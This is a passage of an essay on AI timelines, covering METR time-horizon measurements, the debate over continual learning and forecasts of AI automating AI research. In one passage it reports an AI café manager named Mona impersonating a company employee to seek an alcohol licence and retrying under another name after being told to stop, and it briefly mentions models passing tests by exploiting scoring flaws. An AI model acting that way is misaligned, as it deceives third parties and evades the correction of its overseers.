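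In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), experienced workers graded AI responses to thousands of tasks representative of the labour market. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, which supports the gradual view. The Center for AI Safety found something similar in freelance work, where pass rates were flat or slightly higher for jobs that had taken professionals longer. AI still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but it can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

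A flat line weakens Bricken's argument. If progress stopped in the middle of a crashing wave, AI would already be reliable at many short tasks, and firms could hand those over completely. If it stopped in the middle of a rising tide, AI would be useful for almost everything but would still fail at some tasks of every length. Firms would then keep people in most jobs to catch the failures, unless they found a cheaper way to catch them.

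The study forecasts that AI will succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on their length. But this assumes that AI keeps improving as it has, so it can't show what existing AI would do if progress stalled. The forecast is also for work of "minimally sufficient" quality, a lower standard than Epoch AI's.

Even with success rates this high, a lot of the work would still need checking. If a piece of work has ten steps and failures are independent, AI that succeeds at 88% of steps completes all ten only 28% of the time, and AI that succeeds at 97% completes them 74% of the time. A worker who notices and fixes mistakes can do much better, so AI's ability to check its own work may matter as much as its success rate on single tasks.

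### Signs in the labour market

Job losses would be more direct evidence than benchmarks, but employment also depends on demand, interest rates and how quickly firms change. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest quality thresholds are part of the reason. Until AI's work is good enough to use without a person fixing it, an improvement from 40% to 65% may save a firm little. If many tasks are just below the threshold, another improvement of that size could have a much larger effect.

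Freelancing is a good place to look for early changes, since clients can stop ordering a service without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between types of freelance work. Clients were asking for AI in more kinds of projects and combining skills in new ways, and AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. These findings suggest that freelance work is changing more than it is disappearing. But the study is weak evidence against large losses of work, because AI-related projects can grow while other freelancers lose customers, and both organisations profit from the use of AI.

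Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects jobs to change radically but argues that nothing an AI company achieves in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a reason to doubt Bricken's five-year timeline even if he is right about the technology. But five years isn't sudden, and many office workers could notice changes before every firm has finished adapting.

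### What if progress stopped in December 2026?

Nobody can test the original claim properly, because AI progress didn't stall. Companies have had little reason to spend years fitting a 2025 model to every office job when a better model was due within months. Low scores for 2025 models therefore show what those models could do with the software of the time, but not what they could have done after five years of concentrated work.

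Even so, GPT-5 failed more than 98% of the freelance projects. For Bricken to be right, better tools and extra training would have had to fix most of those failures without any general advance in AI, and reliably enough for firms to stop checking the work. Patel's estimate looks more plausible for a stall in AI progress in mid-2025, although no experiment supports 25% as the exact limit.

Bricken's case is considerably stronger if progress stalls in December 2026. Models are now much better at the office skills that worried Patel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, needed about 75 minutes per task to score 65.7%. Developers would also start with models whose work already meets most of an employer's criteria, so closing the remaining gap with job-specific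 training would take much less work than starting from GPT-5.

It is now quite plausible that existing AI, with five years of such training and better tools, could do most of the separate tasks in many office jobs, but much less likely that it could replace most of the people. The remaining failures are often errors of judgement, such as mistaking the result of a bad set-up for a discovery, which are the hardest for a developer to score and for a busy manager to notice.

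## Must AI learn on the job before it can replace office workers?

Patel doubted that existing AI could replace office workers mainly because it lacks continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. An AI model may be better than the average person on its first day, but it is no better six months later.

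### What a model forgets

A language model does most of its learning in training, when developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Customers then use copies whose weights stay fixed. A model can still learn in a weaker sense during a session, because the conversation so far stays in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Researchers call this in-context learning.

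Patel saw a model learn within a session when he wrote essays with it. Its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and gave it his versions, and its suggestions then improved. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

One remedy is to have the model leave notes for its next session. Patel compared this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written instructions about what went wrong. However good the instructions became, he argued, no beginner could play Charlie Parker just from reading them. Patel had seen a milder version of the problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which summarises long sessions to save space. It often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

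The saxophone comparison suits some jobs better than others. Playing an instrument takes physical skill that nobody can fully put into words, but a lot of office knowledge is written down in manuals and emails. A comment in the code might have kept Claude Code from undoing the improvement. Patel's video editors are more like the saxophonist, since they have learned what he and his audience enjoy and might struggle to explain it.

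Developers can also use reinforcement learning to change a model's weights after its main training. Patel objected that developers would have to build separate exercises for each small part of a job, which his editors never needed because they noticed things for themselves. He could imagine a smarter model inventing its own exercises from a general comment he gave it, but he thought this would be very hard to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also sees continual learning as a major missing ability.

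### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt thought people learn at work through a process much like reinforcement learning. They can tell from a colleague's reaction or the result whether their work went well, and they adjust. Developers could train AI on the same signals without designing exercises for every subtask. He thought AI would currently learn less effectively this way than people do, but only because it is weaker at two things that are already improving.

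One is a model's ability to check its own work. The checks must stay reliable when the model trains against them, or it learns to produce work that passes without being good. The other is sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves from each example or piece of feedback.

Suppose Patel gives a new editor four comments a day, or about 500 in six months. An AI that needed 100 times as many comments to learn the same lessons would take 50 years. If the AI could reliably check its own work, it could learn much faster by re-editing old episodes thousands of times and scoring the results. Learning from other customers' comments would improve its general editing but wouldn't teach it much about Patel's taste.

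Greenblatt expected AI companies to make up for poor sample efficiency with huge amounts of practice, data and compute. They can spend that much on training a model because they train it once and then run many copies. He also thought that better continual learning might well come from improvements to in-context learning, without ongoing changes to the weights. He guessed that companies weren't working harder on learning during deployment because other weaknesses usually limited AI more and were easier to fix.

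### How many lifetimes fit into a training run?

Greenblatt used a simple calculation to show how powerful an AI would be if it learned as efficiently as the best people. He put the computation that a human brain does in a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected AI companies to reach 10²⁷ operations in a single training run soon:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If a model could match the best human learners while using about as much computation as a brain, a company could give it thousands of lifetimes of experience, and it would almost immediately become vastly superhuman. Until such a model exists, AI must either learn less than people do from each example or use much more computation on it. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners, partly because matching them would take AI far beyond human ability, and AI might be able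 to automate research without doing so.

The amount of computation needed to learn from each example also affects how quickly AI might improve after a breakthrough. Patel suggested that an AI able to learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent, because its copies could pool what they learned. But if humanlike learning took 1,000 times as much computation as the brain uses, a 10²⁷-FLOP training run would provide only about three human lifetimes of learning, and progress might be much slower.

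OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, or one lifetime on this measure, and GPT-3 couldn't do any adult's job. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with a little over 1,000 lifetimes of computation, if Greenblatt's later guess is right.

Comparisons like these leave out what people inherit. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that a language model starts from random weights, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to its senses and muscles. He suggested thinking of training as partway between evolution and human learning. On this view, some of the 3,300 lifetimes would make up for what people inherit from evolution, so a trained model might learn a new job much more efficiently than the total suggests.

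### Could AI invent continual learning?

Kokotajlo's 2028 date for continual learning also assumes that automation comes first and speeds up the research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, continual learning develops gradually. In early 2027, the AI company begins adding a round of training on new data every week and later every day, and more of the data comes from real work. Better methods replace this clumsy one around the middle of the year.

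In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover a humanlike learning algorithm, which human researchers had been seeking for most of a century.

He expected companies to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought the human-level kind might take another five to ten years. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed was possible in 2020 and which researchers were still improving five years later. He therefore didn't expect an early version to give one company a decisive lead, since competitors could see roughly how it worked and copy it.

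### Why teach AI to use Excel?

In the December essay, Patel also pointed to AI companies' spending on reinforcement learning environments, practice software in which a model learns tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could then pick up Excel as new employees do. If models won't soon learn that way, he argued, AGI isn't close.

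Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist mentioned that she had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the difficulty, because the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way and she will soon have some other small task that is just as particular. Building a training programme for each task would cost more than it saved.

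He gave robotics as another example. With very little practice, people can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware must already be fairly good. Because AI can't learn as quickly as those operators, companies have to go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

One answer to Patel is that it's more efficient to teach an AI common skills once than to have every copy learn them separately. He accepted this for browsers and other widely used tools, but argued that most jobs also require a lot of knowledge specific to one company.

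Another answer is that companies need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will solve the remaining problems. Patel replied that such a researcher wouldn't need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so companies that train models to make slides must expect them to remain poor at learning on the job. I think this reads too much into their spending. A company that expected continual learning in three years would still want customers to pay for slides in the meantime.

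Amodei gave a stronger answer in the February interview, saying that Anthropic uses these environments to give the model enough variety to handle tasks it hasn't seen, not to teach it every possible skill. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of mostly literary text, and it did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2, trained on text from across the internet, could continue a list of house sizes and prices by estimating the relationship between them, although nobody had taught it to. As the environments become more varied, Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way.

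If he is right, a model that has practised in thousands of environments should learn an unfamiliar program faster than one that has practised in ten. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes this as AI companies' big research bet. They hope that millions of checkable tasks will teach models to keep going on open-ended work for weeks, despite mistakes and ambiguity. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is working. In July 2026 Wiblin said the companies had published nothing he knew of on how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other work.

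### Coding agents improved without it

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make AI agents work, but two months later he had changed his mind. Willison (2026) quotes him as later saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Wiblin identifies the turning point as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers could leave to work unsupervised on substantial projects.

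As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning in the meantime. The best explanation he had heard was that companies used more data and compute, and models made fewer mistakes at each step. Fewer mistakes per step matter a lot in long projects because failures compound. Increasing the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake from 37% to 90%.

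This supports Greenblatt's view that something other than learning was limiting AI in software. His expectations rose most for programming tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives his forecast that AI will soon perform much better on huge software projects, as long as it can check the work easily and doesn't need many new ideas.

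Patel told Amodei that software was a special case because the code acts as an external memory. An agent can read it to find most of what previous programmers knew, and Patel didn't know how many other jobs had anything similar. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if a model can read in one session what a new engineer takes six months to learn, reading can replace learning on the job. He added that unfamiliarity with a company's code wasn't among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code.

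They could both be right about software. For other jobs, a lot depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is written down. Amodei thought an AI editor could watch Patel's old interviews, study the history of edits, read what viewers said online and ask the staff questions. He had a 50/50 hunch that within one to three years (between early 2027 and early 2029), Patel would not prefer a human editor with six months' experience to an AI. He also thought AI might first have to become more reliable at operating a computer.

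Nathan Lambert had made a similar argument in his newsletter, Interconnects. He called Patel's difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", since nobody was giving models all the relevant records of their work. Everything Lambert had published in Interconnects came to an estimated 500,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which would fit into an existing model's context window. He expected better tools for managing context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

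Lambert didn't think such a system would learn as people do, but Patel's 2032 bet doesn't require that. An AI that kept its understanding of his preferences in very good notes would count.

But a model can have the right information and still use it badly, as Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered graph for Epoch AI showed. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI manager called Mona in charge of nearly everything. Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. After being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. A person would normally understand that the objection was to impersonating anyone.

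These are single incidents, and either poor judgement or poor learning could explain them. Tests that give a model one attempt at each task don't help distinguish the two. A more direct test would give an AI and a new employee the same job and the same feedback for several months, then compare how much each had improved.

### Memory, long context and new algorithms

The notes that Patel dismissed in 2025 have become more useful. *Prosaic Continual Learning* looks at how models handle notes saved from earlier sessions, which work much like the summaries in Claude Code. It reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treated notes at the start of its context window as important even when they were irrelevant. Kimi always mentioned a note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. Newer models are better at using memory and finding details in long texts, so the essay predicts that this kind of learning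 will become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027.

Longer context windows would let a model keep the original record and rely less on summaries. Patel pointed out to Amodei that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and he thought they had stayed in roughly the same range since. That slightly understates the growth, because Lambert notes that Claude and Gemini models released by 2025 could take a million or more. But Patel suggested that six months of work might require 10 million or 100 million tokens, and users report that models get worse at using very long contexts.

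Amodei called making contexts longer an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on long contexts as well as offer long contexts to customers, and the chips have to keep a lot of intermediate data in memory. He estimated that a million tokens could hold days or weeks of human learning. He thought in-context learning and broad training might together be enough for AI to match the best human experts. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

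A third approach is to let the weights keep changing while the model works. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older abilities. A model trained to use a new accounting system, for example, might lose its ability to write emails. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from an algorithm they developed. Even if an agent kept its old skills, it would still need to learn enough from a few comments to be useful in an office.

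There is less sign of progress on sample efficiency. Patel argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that it wasn't clear whether training had become much more sample efficient in recent years, because developers had greatly broadened and improved the data. Later that year, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he described an experiment with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did.

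This matters for learning on the job because an employer can't improve the data in the same way. A developer can filter billions of web pages for the most useful ones, but a new editor has to learn from whatever comments the boss makes. The experiment covers only published methods and the first stage of training, so it can't rule out larger improvements in how companies do reinforcement learning.

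### Patel's view in November 2026

Patel now expects much faster progress than he did in 2025, although he still thinks models lack basic learning abilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Yet on 24 November he said GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", even though it can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

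Patel changed his mind and now thinks AI could automate research before it learns as people do. Mathematics persuaded him, because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without showing much ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. He thinks AI research suits such systems even better, because companies care mainly about whether a new method improves results and much less about understanding why. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the systems they produce to have the general abilities that existing models lack.

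So he now expects something close to the order of events that he called super implausible in December 2025. The success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can make discoveries without continual learning, at least where it can check the answer. It is weaker evidence that AI can discover how to achieve continual learning, because researchers would need a reliable way to score each attempt.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answered, argued that most of the work of making AGI is defining measures that models can't exploit. Patel suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Simply winning games would be an easier test. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, predicts that by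 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, though it might need far more practice than a person.

Speed is a major advantage of using games. An automated researcher could test a new learning algorithm on thousands of games in a day, whereas it would take six months to find out whether an AI becomes a good video editor in that time. If algorithms that learn games quickly also learn jobs quickly, AI could search for a solution very fast. Otherwise, the search might produce AIs that play games very well but still can't learn what Patel wants from an editor.

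## How does the length of tasks AI can do become a date?

Nobody yet has a good measure of how well AI learns on the job, so forecasters who want a number to project usually use METR's time horizons instead. That series goes back to 2019 and has risen fairly steadily. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Calculating a date from a time horizon takes one line of arithmetic, but it is much harder to say what the date means.

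### How METR measures a time horizon

Rating tasks by how long they take a human puts very easy and very hard ones on one scale. The set METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as answering a factual question about a programming language. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a programming task that takes about eight hours, which is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies without changing what it does. The hardest take about 30 hours.

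To find these times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours would give four hours. If too few people succeed, or nobody tries, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this happened for 29% of the tasks.

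Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR staff also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

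In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. A β of about 0.6 reproduces both figures and gives this curve:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The last row is a guess, because METR had no tasks that long.

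A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that runs the model again after a failure will therefore often get another failure.

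### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave new estimates based on more tasks. By May, models were completing so many of the longest tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

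| METR's estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months |

Part of the change came from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

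The November figure roughly fits the earlier ones. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two horizons come from different tasks, so there is no reason to expect a closer fit.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. It used METR's time horizons, a combined score from maths benchmarks, the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared how well they predicted later results.

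On every measure except WeirdML, a single steady trend since 2023 fit worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The best fit used one line for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no speed-up, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which isn't how developers have been training their models to work. It also had only about a year of results before reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect.

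The measures on which AI progress sped up come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of work.

### The calculation

The number of months until AI reaches a target length is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Going from 27 hours to a 167-hour working month takes 2.6 doublings, and going to a 2,000-hour working year takes 6.2. Starting from METR's report of 20 November 2026:

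| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 2 months: January 2027 | 4 months: March 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 9 months: September 2027 | 18 months: mid-2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months: autumn 2028 | 43 months: mid-2030 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents affect software companies, makes the same projection for the same targets. It says these dates follow if the trend continues and are not a forecast of when AI will replace products.

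Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in January 2026, which she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a bit less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because recent progress looked faster than that. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast was much too low. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her 24, but the tasks have changed so much that the match may be partly luck.

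### How much do measurement errors matter?

If METR's starting horizon is twice as long as it should be, AI needs one extra doubling to reach any target. Every date in the table is then 3.6 or seven months later, depending on the doubling time. Even a large error in the horizon therefore changes the date fairly little.

The errors may well be large. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from about five hours to 66. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on just five of them.

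Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Lee points out that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

The shape of the curve can also give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

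The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. On the fast trend, a factor of 2.3 would shift dates by about four months, and a 10% change in the doubling time would shift the date for year-long tasks by about two months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend.

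Nguyen and Fithian raise the deeper problem that multiplying a task's length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty. When they estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length, they found that it hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the dates in the table depend on how much harder a year-long project is than a 30-hour one, and nobody has data on that.

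### Which horizon would automate a job?

It isn't clear which row of the table a forecaster should use, because some work splits into separate pieces more easily than other work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a reliable AI with a short horizon could take over a job made up of such problems. But a year-long research project requires choices in January that still make sense in October, and even a one-month horizon may be too short for that.

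Most employers would also want more than a 50% chance of success. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. For Opus 4.6 the gap was about tenfold. A tenfold gap adds 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months on the fast trend and 23 on the slow one. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so the gap should delay the date without slowing later progress.

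This gives a way to check Greenblatt's 2025 route to 2032. In its first stage, AI completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time by about mid-2029. If the gap is still tenfold, the best 80% horizon is now about 2.7 hours and will reach a month between September 2028 and May 2030. His date is near the middle of that range, so this stage looks about right, or somewhat slow if the recent pace continues.

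The people METR times are also new to each task, as a new hire would be. METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long someone who does similar work every day would take. If an established employee needs a third of the time, a 27-hour horizon covers only nine hours of that employee's work, which adds about six months to the date on the fast trend and 11 months on the slow one.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR has found that AI performs substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it. METR expects AI's time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

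In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure this gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, horizons based on METR's series were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months on the fast trend and almost three years on the slow one.

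Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This matters more for the date, because a widening gap means the horizon on real work takes longer to double. However, Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not METR measurements. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse relative to staff than it is. In the spring, Greenblatt had put the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three, and he didn't think it was growing quickly.

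METR doesn't treat a long horizon as proof that a model can automate research either. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Could growth be faster than exponential?

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. Suppose instead that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. AI could then do month-long tasks after 8.7 months instead of 9.5, and year-long tasks after 17 months instead of 22. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029.

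An infinite horizon means that longer tasks are no longer harder for the model, so it completes at least half of them however long they are. Greenblatt thinks AI could reach this point by becoming good enough at noticing and recovering from its mistakes. A model that can always recover can keep working for as long as the task requires. Each doubling of the horizon would then get easier as AI approached that point.

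The data don't show whether growth in the length of tasks AI can do keeps accelerating. In March 2025 METR found that an exponential curve fit its data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date. A year later Epoch AI found that growth had sped up, but couldn't tell whether the pace changed once, when reasoning models appeared, or keeps increasing. The two possibilities imply similar horizons for the next few months but very different ones for 2029.

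### Why cheap checking makes AI's tasks longer

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also estimated how much longer AI's horizons are on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He thought that on 1 March, publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, though he thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible. He had expected a factor of about four. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work.

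Part of Greenblatt's evidence was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He also gave AI two software projects that he thought would each take a person three to 30 years, and he judged that it did three to 12 months of useful work on each. One of the programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start and sometimes had to tell the AI to keep going. No one timed people on these projects, so his figures are much rougher than METR's.

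AI benefits in two ways when work is easy to check. During training, it simplifies reinforcement learning and lets developers see quickly whether a new training method works. When doing a task, the AI can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Greenblatt said he hadn't properly accounted for the two advantages together.

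Developers can easily score some tasks in training even though the AI can't check its own answers while working, for example because only the developers have an answer key. Greenblatt thinks AI is much worse at these tasks than at those it can check itself, and that it is worse still, by a smaller margin, at tasks developers can't easily score either.

The long horizons also come with low reliability. Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but thought the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. Even so, the finding was one of the reasons he nearly doubled his estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

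### Why judgment improves more slowly

Greenblatt got a very different result when he asked AI to improve AI research that people had already optimised well. He estimated that it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. The AI wasn't good at finding ideas or deciding which ones deserved more time, and it spent most of its effort on small adjustments. Testing an adjustment can show that it helped, but not that a completely different idea would have helped more.

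METR found similar weaknesses in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Greenblatt suggests that models get their judgment mostly from pretraining, the initial training on enormous amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. He doesn't think judgment transfers well between fields. So where developers can't easily score the work, judgment improves only as fast as pretraining, which he thinks is perhaps two to three times slower than overall AI progress. But he thought pretraining might advance unusually quickly in 2026, which could let judgment catch up somewhat.

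A forecaster can therefore accept METR's trend and still expect to wait until 2032. Suppose AI's horizon on work that needs a lot of judgment is one hour and doubles every nine months, 2.5 times as long as it takes to double on METR's tasks. A month-long project is then 7.4 doublings away, and AI reaches it in June 2032. If the horizon starts at four hours, the date is December 2030. Both starting points are invented, because nobody has found a good way to time and score this kind of work.

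## How do forecasters model AI that speeds up AI research?

Extending METR's trend in a straight line assumes that AI research will continue at the pace that produced the trend. The resulting forecast may be too late, because AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes a loop in which more capable AI speeds up AI research, which makes AI more capable still. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. In 2027, the loop takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in about a year.

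### What can slow the loop down

The loop doesn't have to run away, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Forecasters often borrow a formula for this from growth economics:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

Here S is software efficiency, or how much ability developers get from each unit of compute. β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.6, each time S doubles, researchers need about 1.5 times as much effort to keep improving it at the same rate.

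Suppose each doubling of S makes AI enough better at research to raise total research effort 1.6-fold. The next doubling then takes about 5% less time than the last, and progress keeps speeding up even without new chips. If research effort rises only 1.3-fold, each doubling takes about 17% longer than the last. A fairly small difference in this increase therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody has measured the increase or β well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) allows β to be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

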